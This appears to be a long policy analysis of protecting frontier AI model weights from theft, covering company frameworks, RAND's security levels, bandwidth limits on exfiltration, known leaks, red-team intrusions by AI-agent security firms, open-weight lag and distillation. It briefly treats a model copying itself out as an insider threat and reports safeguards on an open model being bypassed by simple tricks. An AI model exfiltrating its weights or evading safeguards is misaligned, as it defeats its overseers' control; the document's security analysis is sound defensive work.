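On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories include companies that publish model weights and companies that withhold them. The accord might improve security without setting any rule about it, because a thorough auditor of internal controls would ask who can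 copy the weights.

### What the companies promise

The state laws hold companies to their own frameworks, so the exact wording of those documents matters more now than when they were only public promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, uses a series of AI Safety Levels to match stronger protections to more capable models. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the third level, ASL-3, for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

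In the March 2025 version of the policy, ASL-3 security was meant to protect weights from criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's employees, and state hackers who used broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, nor did it cover about ten other groups with comparable resources. A revised version, which took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic announced that it had activated the standard, also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or who could ask for more access.

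These sophisticated insiders could steal the weights most easily, because they may already be past most of the defences an outsider would face. Since the standard excludes them, Anthropic could meet it without being confident of stopping them. The company did take some precautions against such people, announcing that two people would have to authorise certain access to weights. If the contractor who robbed Ash had been a trusted engineer, Ash could have lost its weights and still kept a promise worded like Anthropic's.

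Anthropic reorganised the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports in version 3, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This greatly weakens the old promise on weight security, under which a company that could not protect a dangerous model was supposed to stop until it could.

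The other large developers' 2025 frameworks define their security duties differently. xAI aimed to prevent motivated non-state actors from stealing critical information about its models. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale. It planned SL2 protection, which Nevo thought too weak, for models that could help cause mass casualties, and recommended higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI based its security controls on a model's capabilities, with stricter conditions for models it rated "High" or "Critical".

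Although Meta was then best known for publishing its models, its framework of February 2025 committed it not to release any model it judged to be high-risk. Instead, it would limit access to a core research team and protect the model against hacking and theft. If a model posed a critical risk, Meta would stop development and restrict access further, with as much protection as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial limit allows Meta to weigh its costs against public safety even for the most dangerous models.

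Stelling and her colleagues, most of whom work for the non-profit SaferAI, published a comparison of twelve such frameworks in December 2025. They scored each one on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that combined its competitors' best commitments would have scored 54 per cent.

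Security against theft falls under what the researchers call risk treatment, where the median score was 21 per cent and the best combination of existing promises would again have scored 54 per cent. The category also includes safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe, so these scores do not measure security alone. The study examined what companies had written, and a company may protect its weights better or worse than its documents suggest. SaferAI scored the frameworks against a standard its founder had helped to write, and other specialists might weight the criteria differently.

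The study's more useful finding is that companies often hedged their commitments, writing that they "may consider" a step or would act "as appropriate". Several also measured their risks against those of their competitors. Such wording makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has broken its word, which is a serious weakness now that a regulator may have to prove it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Illinois's outside auditors could make up for some of that from 2028, but they will also have trouble checking vague commitments.

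### Which position each instrument takes

The withdrawn export rule came closest to the custody argument, which holds that keeping powerful weights creates a special duty. The rule applied only to closed models, so a company could avoid it by publishing the weights. But it was meant to protect American security and foreign policy, while the custody argument covers anyone a stolen model might injure. The exemption for published weights was also a concession to openness, which is hard to reconcile with the custody argument when a model is really dangerous.

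European law comes closest to the view that a developer's duties should depend on what its model can do. It covers open and closed models, requires developers of both to guard their weights before any publication, and makes signatories of the code consider whether publication would be safe. The exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one also fits this view, because it is based on how much a theft would add to the danger. It would fit better if companies had to compare dangerous abilities as well as general capabilities.

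The state laws combine the capability and consistency arguments. Their thresholds apply whether or not a company publishes its weights, which fits the capability argument. But they also depend on revenue, which is a poor guide to danger, so a small company with a very dangerous model is exempt from the framework duty. The duties on covered companies are closer to the consistency argument, which was weak because a company could withdraw its claims or never make any. The states now require these companies to make claims, publish them and keep to them until they openly change them. New York's original requirement of reasonable protection would have gone further, by giving companies a duty to the public similar to the one the Florida court imposed on laboratories with anthrax.

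Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and xAI's promise are versions of the duty to guard what one keeps, but they cover only some kinds of thieves. Meta's framework is closer to the capability view, since it made publication depend on the model's risk and required protection for models judged too risky to publish. The White House Accord does not clearly favor any of the three positions, because outside auditors and board committees would be compatible with all of them.

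None of these laws fully adopts the openness position, but its supporters have lost less than they feared. University groups are unlikely to train models at the scale the state laws cover, and the laws do not stop researchers from publishing their methods. The duties concern weights and the systems that hold them, apart from the word "algorithms" in a European recital, so closed developers still keep their insights secret mostly by choice.

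## Whether weights can be protected, and what has been stolen so far

Lawmakers have so far let developers decide which attackers to guard against. A stricter duty would have to specify a level of protection, and it would be unfair to require one that no company can reach. Whether a company can protect its weights from theft depends mainly on the attacker, since measures that stop a criminal gang may barely delay a foreign intelligence agency. The usual measure of protection is the five-level scale from RAND's 2024 study.

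### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 staff at leading AI companies, six government information security specialists and two experts on insider threats. They sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, ranging from amateurs to the most capable states carrying out their few top-priority operations.

The researchers then listed 38 ways to get at weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking, such as exploiting faulty software or using someone else's password. Another covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation. The rest cover eavesdropping and attacks on isolated networks, physical entry, suppliers, and people whom an attacker can bribe, threaten or plant on the staff. The researchers generally included a method if someone had used it in a real attack. They included a few others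 because experts thought them likely or knew of cases that had never become public.

The experts then scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with only basic defences. They counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if reaching them took further steps. Most experts commented on a minority of the methods, and RAND combined their views into what it called a "center of mass" of opinion, leaving out claims that known attacks contradicted. The scores are therefore informed guesses about a typical company, and a well-defended AI developer should do better. Each score covers a single operation, so an attacker who keeps trying has a higher chance of success.

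RAND used the scores to build the levels, placing each defence against a particular method in the lowest level whose attacker scored more than 1 for that method. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker but higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a company needs defences against them only if it wants to keep out states. The experts then revised the lists over several rounds.

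| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Few central copies, software that lets staff use the weights without reading them, two independent layers of defence |
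| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights while chips are using them, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for preventing ordinary theft, because SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Even if Ash, the imaginary company whose contractor stole its weights, had fully met SL2, the theft might still have happened. RAND's SL3 covers sophisticated insiders, but Anthropic's similarly named ASL-3 standard does not.

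To reduce the danger from insiders, RAND suggested limits on access at SL3. At most 100 people could run their own code on the weights, and only through a system that restricts how much data comes out. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless a company cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

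The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A regulator could therefore require SL2 or SL3 with some confidence that the measures would work as intended, but the advice on SL4 and SL5 is much more disputed.

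RAND also mostly assumed that the thief was a foreign state acting in secret. A company is much less likely to be able to protect its weights from its own government if that government is willing to use its powers at home.

### From benchmarks to standards

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 controls, or security requirements, for the third level. RAND adapted them from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue that many security teams already use. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible, and are meant to protect weights against organised crime and insiders. RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months.

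A list of 262 controls makes a duty at SL3 much easier to enforce, because an auditor can check them one by one. An auditor has little to check against when a law requires only "adequate" protection. But RAND acknowledged in 2024 that a company may concentrate on the list and neglect a danger specific to its own systems.

SL5 is at a much earlier stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft published in March 2026 on behalf of a non-profit task force. Contributors included the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head of security at Anthropic, although the draft does not necessarily represent their views. The draft contains a few dozen controls, mostly ones that a company would have to plan years ahead, such as special buildings and hardware. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate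 it within six months of deciding to.

The attacker in the draft has the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, along with access that a state has built up over decades. To keep this attacker out, Thiergart and colleagues would disconnect the developer's research network from the internet. Within that network, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only code that the company had tested and signed could run there, and hardware would limit how quickly data could leave. Researchers could run less thoroughly checked code on the rest of the isolated network, where it would have no direct access to the weights.

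The draft would also require at least two authorised staff to be present whenever anyone was in the secure area, and nobody could bring in a wireless device. The company would vet staff more thoroughly the closer they came to the weights. The draft counts a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, but leaves measures aimed specifically at such a model to later versions.

More spending alone could not solve all of a company's remaining problems today. Experts told RAND in 2024 that confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, would be a major improvement but was not yet ready for everyday use. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chipmakers do not promise protection against physical attacks. The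 draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. It recommends screening all incoming data for hidden attacks on the models, but says the best available methods would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

### What protection costs

Few public figures exist for the financial cost. The price of SL3 depends heavily on which security measures a company already has, and many of the experts RAND consulted believed organisations had adopted many of the lower-level ones. Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars was for government-owned data centres at the top of the scale, so it is a poor guide to what one company would pay for SL3.

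SL5 would be expensive mainly because companies cannot add it to existing buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues base their proposed buildings on the rules for rooms where American officials handle the most sensitive intelligence, with shielding against stray radio signals and sensors at every entrance. New security features in chips take years to develop, and a company has to ask the chipmaker for them while the chip is still being designed. A developer that orders any of this only once its model is dangerous will get it too late.

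For many companies, slower research may matter more than the financial cost. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally needs full access to the weights, so according to RAND it does not meet any of the three forms of access suggested for SL3. Researchers could still use it on an isolated network, but that costs more and is harder to provide for many people. Studying how models work internally is also an important way to check that they are safe, so making weights harder to steal might slow the research a company needs to judge how dangerous its models are.

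SL5 would go further and forbid researchers to write and run code interactively in the weight enclaves. It might also prevent a company from training one model across several data centres, because today's methods send a great deal of data between sites and the draft would require anything above the outbound limit to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues mention that sites could exchange updates by disk once a day, but they call this workaround speculative and list the effect on multi-site training as an open question. The size of the delay is also unknown at lower levels. Aschenbrenner's figure of 10 per cent was an illustration, and a measurement from a company that had reached SL3 would be far more useful.

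The largest cost of SL5 may be lost sales, because customers could not reach a model on a network with no internet connection. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 could still make sense for a company close to automating its own AI research, because such a model might be worth more inside the company than on the market. A duty to reach SL5 would in effect require companies to stop selling their current products. RAND reached a similar conclusion in 2024, when it called for more research on how to protect a model at SL5 while customers use it.

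A reasonable duty for a company selling a dangerous model would therefore be to meet SL3 now and add elements of SL4 as the hardware matures. A company that expects to build a much more capable model would also have to start early on the security measures that take years to put in place. If it couldn't protect that model while selling it, it would have to keep the model offline.

### How long a thief needs to copy a model

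One of the most useful defences relies on the size of the weights. A leading model's weights are far larger than its answers, which are mostly text. A company can therefore limit how fast data leaves its servers, delaying a thief by weeks without disrupting most legitimate use.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes. The whole file is then two trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes. If the company limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte (a million bytes) a second, copying takes:

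2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days.

Over an unrestricted one-gigabit connection, the same file would take less than four and a half hours. Compression would shorten these times, so RAND advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. On that assumption, a thief limited to 1 megabyte a second might need little more than two days instead of 23, so a careful company would set a much lower limit.

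How low the limit can go depends on what the system is for. At 200 bytes a second per customer, which is much faster than anyone reads, 1 megabyte a second is enough for 5,000 customers at once. A popular service has far more than that, so it would need a higher total limit or many separately restricted machines. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would do little good and would badly hamper legitimate work.

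Much less data needs to leave the protected system for researchers inside a company. RAND gives the example of a server that lets out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, the 2-terabyte file would take about 570 years to copy, or 57 years if a thief needed only a tenth of it.

Unlike a 57-year delay, a 23-day delay protects the weights only if the company is watching outgoing data closely and can stop the transfer quickly. According to RAND, most of the skilled and persistent groups that break into networks remain there for years before anyone discovers them. Thiergart and colleagues want a limit on outgoing data so low that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed, and they want hardware to enforce it so that a thief who had taken over the software could not raise it.

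This defence fails if dangerous models become small. A model with 10 billion weights would take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and an attacker could copy it out in about five and a half hours under the same limit of 1 megabyte per second. A network limit also does not stop someone from walking out with a disk, which is why SL3 includes guards and regular searches for unauthorised devices.

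### What thieves, leakers and testers have taken

The known cases fall into two periods, one around 2023 and the other in the second half of 2026.

| When | Company | Who did it | What they took or reached | Weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Google | An engineer, convicted in January 2026 | Files on AI chips and data-centre software | No |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | A hacker | Staff discussions of the company's technology | No |
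| March 2023 | Meta | An unknown person | The first LLaMA model | Yes |
| January 2024 | Mistral | An employee of a customer | An older model | Yes |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Hacktron AI, a security company | Internal code repository | No |
| October 2026 (arrest) | OpenAI | An engineer, according to the charge | Allegedly, conversations in a meeting room | No |
| October 2026 (disclosed) | Anthropic | Cathedral, a security company | Meeting transcripts, pay data, internal messages | No |

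In both cases that involved weights, the developer had already given copies to other people. Meta had sent LLaMA to approved researchers before someone posted it online. Mistral, a French company, had supplied a model to customers for early testing, and its chief executive blamed the leak on an employee of one of them. RAND counts LLaMA, and arguably the Mistral model, among the most capable models of their time. No one has shown that either leak involved a break-in at the developer. Both would have been less likely under the SL3 benchmark, which limits weights to a few centrally managed places.

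The Google engineer, Linwei Ding, copied confidential files to a personal account while building ties with technology companies in China. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run large models, so they were closer to algorithmic insights than to weights. According to prosecutors, Google discovered the copying only at the end of 2023, months after it happened, when it learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company.

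In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. He did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff that April but did not inform the public or the FBI, because they believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government and had taken no customer data. The public learned of the intrusion from the New York Times in July 2024. By then, at least one employee had warned the board that OpenAI's security was too weak.

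The Hacktron and Cathedral break-ins were tests, and the testers reported what they found. According to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), three Hacktron researchers started from OpenAI's public developer forum and reached its internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They spent under $3,000 on AI tools, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward. Companies keep many of their methods in code, so a thief with the same access could have learned a good deal, and a competitor might have paid far more than $6,500 for it.

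Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for flaws in its systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents to attack business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and the agents broke in within 12 hours. According to Inc. Russia, citing the Washington Post, the agents could read Slack messages in which staff discussed the company's most advanced models. The hacker who broke into OpenAI three years earlier had found a similar source of information.

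Anthropic said that Cathedral had reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and not its code, its weights or customers' conversations with its models. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts, since Anthropic depends on its customers' trust and Cathedral sells cybersecurity, including to the US government. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings. He considered them serious and, according to Infobae, thought Anthropic could have done much better.

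Inc. Russia also reports that an unnamed Trump administration official thought Chinese agencies would probably have little difficulty getting in if a company only months old could do it. That is a fair worry about a developer's office systems, but the case provides much less evidence about its weights, which a company can guard far more strictly.

Infobae similarly describes each AI company as two businesses, one that guards its models closely and one that runs its offices on the same software as any other company. It concludes that the protections around the models withstood the three incidents of 2026. This is too reassuring, because those protections may not have been tested. The published accounts do not describe a serious attempt on the weights by Hacktron or Cathedral, and the third incident, the alleged planting of a hidden recorder in a television in OpenAI's executive meeting room,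 could not have captured any weights. By RAND's definition, an attack on office systems can also count as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, for example by revealing who has access to them. Neither company has published the details needed to tell whether Cathedral's attack did so.

Insiders and people with legitimate access account for a large share of the few known cases. A customer's employee leaked Mistral's model, a Google engineer copied his employer's files, and prosecutors have accused an OpenAI engineer of planting the recorder. The person who posted LLaMA probably had Meta's approval to use it or got it from someone who did. In 2024 the experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that insiders were a significant danger, though they disagreed about much else. These cases support that view and are a strong reason to prefer SL3 to SL2 as the minimum for a dangerous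 model.

### Why the lack of a known theft proves little

The second International AI Safety Report found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. None of the break-ins that became public between then and early December 2026 is known to have involved the theft of weights. A developer could cite this record as proof that its existing security is good enough.

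A company may never notice that someone has copied a file. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that most of the major state operations they knew about had never become public. An intelligence agency that had stolen a model would have good reason to use it secretly. Companies may also keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year about a less serious intrusion. California's law usually does not require them to report a theft until someone has been hurt.

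The absence of public reports is better evidence against some kinds of theft than others. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks quickly became public because people posted the files online. If a gang had been selling copies of a leading closed model, customers, rivals or the police would probably have noticed, but a state that kept a stolen copy on its own computers would leave far fewer traces.

A sum with invented numbers makes the difference clearer. Suppose someone believes there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has stolen a leading model, and that such a theft would have become public one time in ten. Hearing nothing should lower this estimate only slightly:

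(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18, or 18 per cent.

Now suppose the thief is a gang selling copies, and its theft would have become public eight times in ten. The absence of public reports should then lower the estimate from the same 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. The public record is therefore some evidence against theft by criminals who sell what they steal, but it should hardly change estimates of theft by states.

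States' ability to steal weights also does not mean that they have done so. RAND's scores describe what attackers can do against a typical company, and a state may have had more pressing targets. The models of 2026 are far more valuable than earlier ones, so the lack of known thefts in past years is a poor guide to the next few.

### What would settle the question

Realistic tests would provide the best evidence about whether a company can protect its weights. For SL3, RAND recommends hiring an elite, well-funded outside team, giving it access to the system's design, and having it act as both a dishonest employee and an outside attacker. For SL4, it adds regular attempts to steal the weights themselves. Testers could avoid risking a real model by trying to steal a harmless file of the same size from the same storage. If companies published how long the testers had, how much they spent and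 how far they got, outsiders could compare developers. Hacktron and Cathedral have in effect produced such figures for office systems and code, but outsiders would need separate figures for the weights.

Better reporting could help establish whether anyone has already stolen weights. If American states adopted the European code's five-day rule for reporting stolen weights, regulators could at least publish the number of cases without naming the companies. However, companies can report only the thefts they detect. The public would depend on intelligence agencies to disclose the rest. These agencies may learn that a rival state has stolen a model, but they often keep this secret to protect their sources.

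One successful break-in by testers would show that a company's weights were not safe, but a failed attempt would show only that those testers could not get in with the budget they had. RAND warns against judging a system by what it would cost to break into it from scratch, because states develop their tools in advance and reuse them many times. A developer that withstands a million-dollar test may therefore still lose its weights to a state agency that already has the tools.

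## How much guarding weights gains when open models are months behind

A company can spend heavily to guard its weights, only for another developer to release a similar model a few months later that anyone can download for free. Critics conclude that strong security for closed models does little for the public and mainly protects sales. That is true of any model that open ones have already overtaken. For a newer model, the public benefit depends largely on how long open developers take to catch up and on what thieves and defenders can do in the meantime.

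### Marginal risk applied to theft

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for judging how much danger a published model adds. An analyst first names a specific threat, including who would carry it out and how, then assesses how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models make the threat worse than closed models and older tools such as web search already do. The analyst then considers how easily people could defend themselves against the added danger, and finally states any assumptions and doubts. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies of misuse had often skipped some of these steps, and that the research was insufficient to show how much danger open models added.

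That judgement was about much weaker models. ComplexDiscovery's July 2026 article *Open weights, open questions* observes that evidence about what models can do has since grown faster than evidence about the harm they cause.

The same steps work for theft, with some changes. The fourth step has to compare what this particular thief could do with the stolen model to what he could do without it, including by running any model he can download. The result holds only until an open model catches up with the stolen one, because the stolen model adds no danger after that. The fifth step usually gives a worse result for a theft than for a release, because defenders get no copy from a secret theft.

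The contractor's theft from Ash would therefore add almost nothing to the hospital's danger if the gang could already download a model able to carry out the same attack. The European code exempts weaker models for this reason. If the best open model would fail halfway through the attack, the theft would put the hospital in more danger until an open model could complete it.

### How far behind open models are

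Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single index of ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. This method favours open models, because it treats an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the scores. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average gap rose to six months.

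In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) gives newer figures, based on an index designed for comparing models over time. Raschka counts the days from the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as well as an open model to the publication of the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it still led the open models and was 93 days behind, since the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model arrives. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures can understate how long it takes to match a given closed model, because the closed model in each pair may be somewhat better than the open one.

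It is less clear whether the gap is closing. Casper and colleagues, writing in March 2026, cited older estimates of 6 to 12 months. Mozilla, an advocate of open models, estimated 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla based its estimate on the length of tasks that models can complete, which it calculated was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, open models would catch up in about a year. But Epoch's average gap widened slightly, from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

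General indexes are a poor guide to danger, so tests of hacking ability are more useful here. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two Chinese open models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

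AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking in its time, so V4-Pro may be more than seven months behind the best closed models. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It warned that the narrower gap did not show whether open models could match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

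Other measurements of hacking ability fall in a similar range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research found a gap of 5.7 months, using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. Barry's October article, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the gap for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 on an Epoch index of hacking ability.

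An open model can be much further behind in one skill than it is on average. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when Moonshot published its weights. But according to the news site The Decoder, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on real flaws in the Chrome browser. A thief who wanted to write attacks on browsers would have gained far more than 95 days by stealing one of those American models.

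All of these figures compare models that the public can use in some form. The real gap may be wider because, as Epoch notes, closed developers do not always release their most capable models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. A thief inside a developer's network could take an unreleased model that no outsider has measured.

### An example of a thief's advantage

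The following sum is an illustration. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for two months before launching it, and an open model matches it four months after the launch. A thief copies the weights on the first day of internal use and needs a month to get them running. His advantage over people who wait for the open model is:

2 + 4 − 1 = 5 months.

The table shows how the gain from guarding weights changes with the lag and the date of the theft. In the last column, the thief steals the model two months after launch, so he has already missed the months when it was internal and the first two months of the lag.

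| Open-weight lag after launch | Advantage if he steals the model two months before launch | Advantage if he steals it two months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | None |
| 4 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| 7 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 13 months | 9 months |
| No open model catches up | As long as the model is useful | As long as the model is useful |

When open models are four months behind, an early theft is worth five times as much as a late one. A developer that tightens security only at launch leaves the model exposed when it is most worth stealing. Guarding the weights matters most when no open equivalent is coming, perhaps because every developer that could publish one has decided that doing so would be too dangerous.

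The calculation leaves out the time that people who wait for the open model need to set it up, which would bring the thief's advantage closer to six months. A thief may also steal more than once. An intruder who stayed in the network for years and copied each new model would always be about five months ahead of everyone who relied on open ones.

If open models are five months behind, the harm from a stolen model depends on what it can do that they can't. If it only writes slightly better emails, nobody is much worse off. But if it finds unknown flaws in most of the world's software, having it five months before open models catch up could be enough for a thief to break into thousands of organisations.

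### A state, a gang and a rival company

A state with its own AI laboratories already has a good alternative to a stolen model. If its best laboratory is three months behind, theft gains it about three months from the model's launch, plus any period before launch when the developer was using the model internally. It also has the chips and engineers to start at once. The state may have unpublished models too, in which case it gains less than the open-weight lag suggests. But it can do more with each month than other thieves, because it can run many copies, use them to speed up its own research, and study the weights directly. A state without strong laboratories would gain more time, since it would otherwise have to wait for an open release, though it might struggle to find enough chips.

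A criminal group is short of computing power. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's suggested set-up for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more specialised chips, and another common set-up needs at least eight of NVIDIA's most powerful chips. A gang would have to rent such machines under a false name or hijack them. If getting them took three months, the gang's advantage in the example would fall from five months to three. Many gangs would be better off waiting for an open model, which is free and legal to download.

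The same hardware shortage limits what gangs would gain by waiting for open models. In Mozilla's report, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A gang with one server is therefore further behind than the overall lag between open and closed models implies, but it couldn't run most stolen flagship models either. Guarding weights mainly keeps them from large, well-funded gangs. It would also keep them from small gangs if developers manage to fit dangerous abilities into small models.

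A rival company can't openly sell a stolen model, because the developer might recognise it and sue. The rival could still use the model privately to produce training material for its own, though it can get much of that benefit without stealing the weights. Most of the loss would fall on the developer, so the public has less at stake than when a gang or a hostile state steals the same weights. The public has more at stake if the rival publishes the model it trains this way or guards the stolen copy badly.

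### Copying ability through the front door

To distil a stronger model (the teacher), a developer sends it a very large number of questions and trains its own weaker model (the student) to produce the same answers. The student can learn in a short time what the teacher's developer discovered through long and expensive experiments. It learns even more if it is also trained on the teacher's reasoning, the working that many models write out before they answer, so closed developers usually hide most of it. In October 2026, researchers at the firm Xint said that a flaw in an OpenAI system had let them move such reasoning between models. Townsend (2026) explains in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that this could make distillation cheaper.

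In distillation, the student model never receives the teacher's weights, and it learns only what the questions put to the teacher cover. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch. He thinks it can't bring China level with the United States but can bring it to "within a few months". That would make distillation one cause of the short lag. Anthropic would profit from the action he wants against distillation, so his estimate needs independent support.

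The main public dispute in 2026 concerned Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 22 July, six days after its launch, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. He also accused Moonshot of using export-restricted NVIDIA chips in Thailand, according to ComplexDiscovery. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, called the alleged distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage", and the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions. The day before Kratsios's statement, Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin had denied earlier accusations and credited K3's progress to the company's own architecture. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called Kratsios's comments entirely unfounded.

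Several AI researchers doubted that Moonshot had enough time to distill Fable 5. Raschka's figures imply that Anthropic released the model on 9 June, only 37 days before K3's launch. They also show that public closed models had reached K3's overall score by late April, so Moonshot did not need Fable to reach it. None of this rules out a smaller operation or the distillation of earlier models. Access logs, payment records and Moonshot's training data could settle the matter, but the two companies hold these. Developers routinely use distillation on their own models, and the dispute is about permission and scale.

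By September, American AI companies were warning the authorities about more sophisticated distillation methods. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that developers may find it fairly easy to stop direct distillation attempts, but harder to stop people from buying records of others' conversations with a model. Even if a company closed every suspicious account, it could not control what its honest customers did with their transcripts.

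Distillation reduces what a company gains by guarding its weights. If it cut the lag in the example from four months to two, the thief's advantage would fall from five months to three. But outsiders can't distil a model until they can query it, so before launch, anyone outside the company who wants the model's abilities has to steal the weights or get help from an insider. If developers or governments stopped distillation, the lag would probably grow, and stolen weights would become more valuable.

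Filters may also prevent the student from learning some dangerous abilities. The Decoder's report on the Chrome tests raised distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at writing attacks. If closed models refuse most requests for such attacks, a student trained on their answers would see few examples to copy. Someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals and collect as many examples as they wanted.

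### Time to repair software

AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders who can already use the best closed models. For example, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before criminals had a similar model. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they wrote that a similar model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had arrived. Simple tricks defeated its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests.

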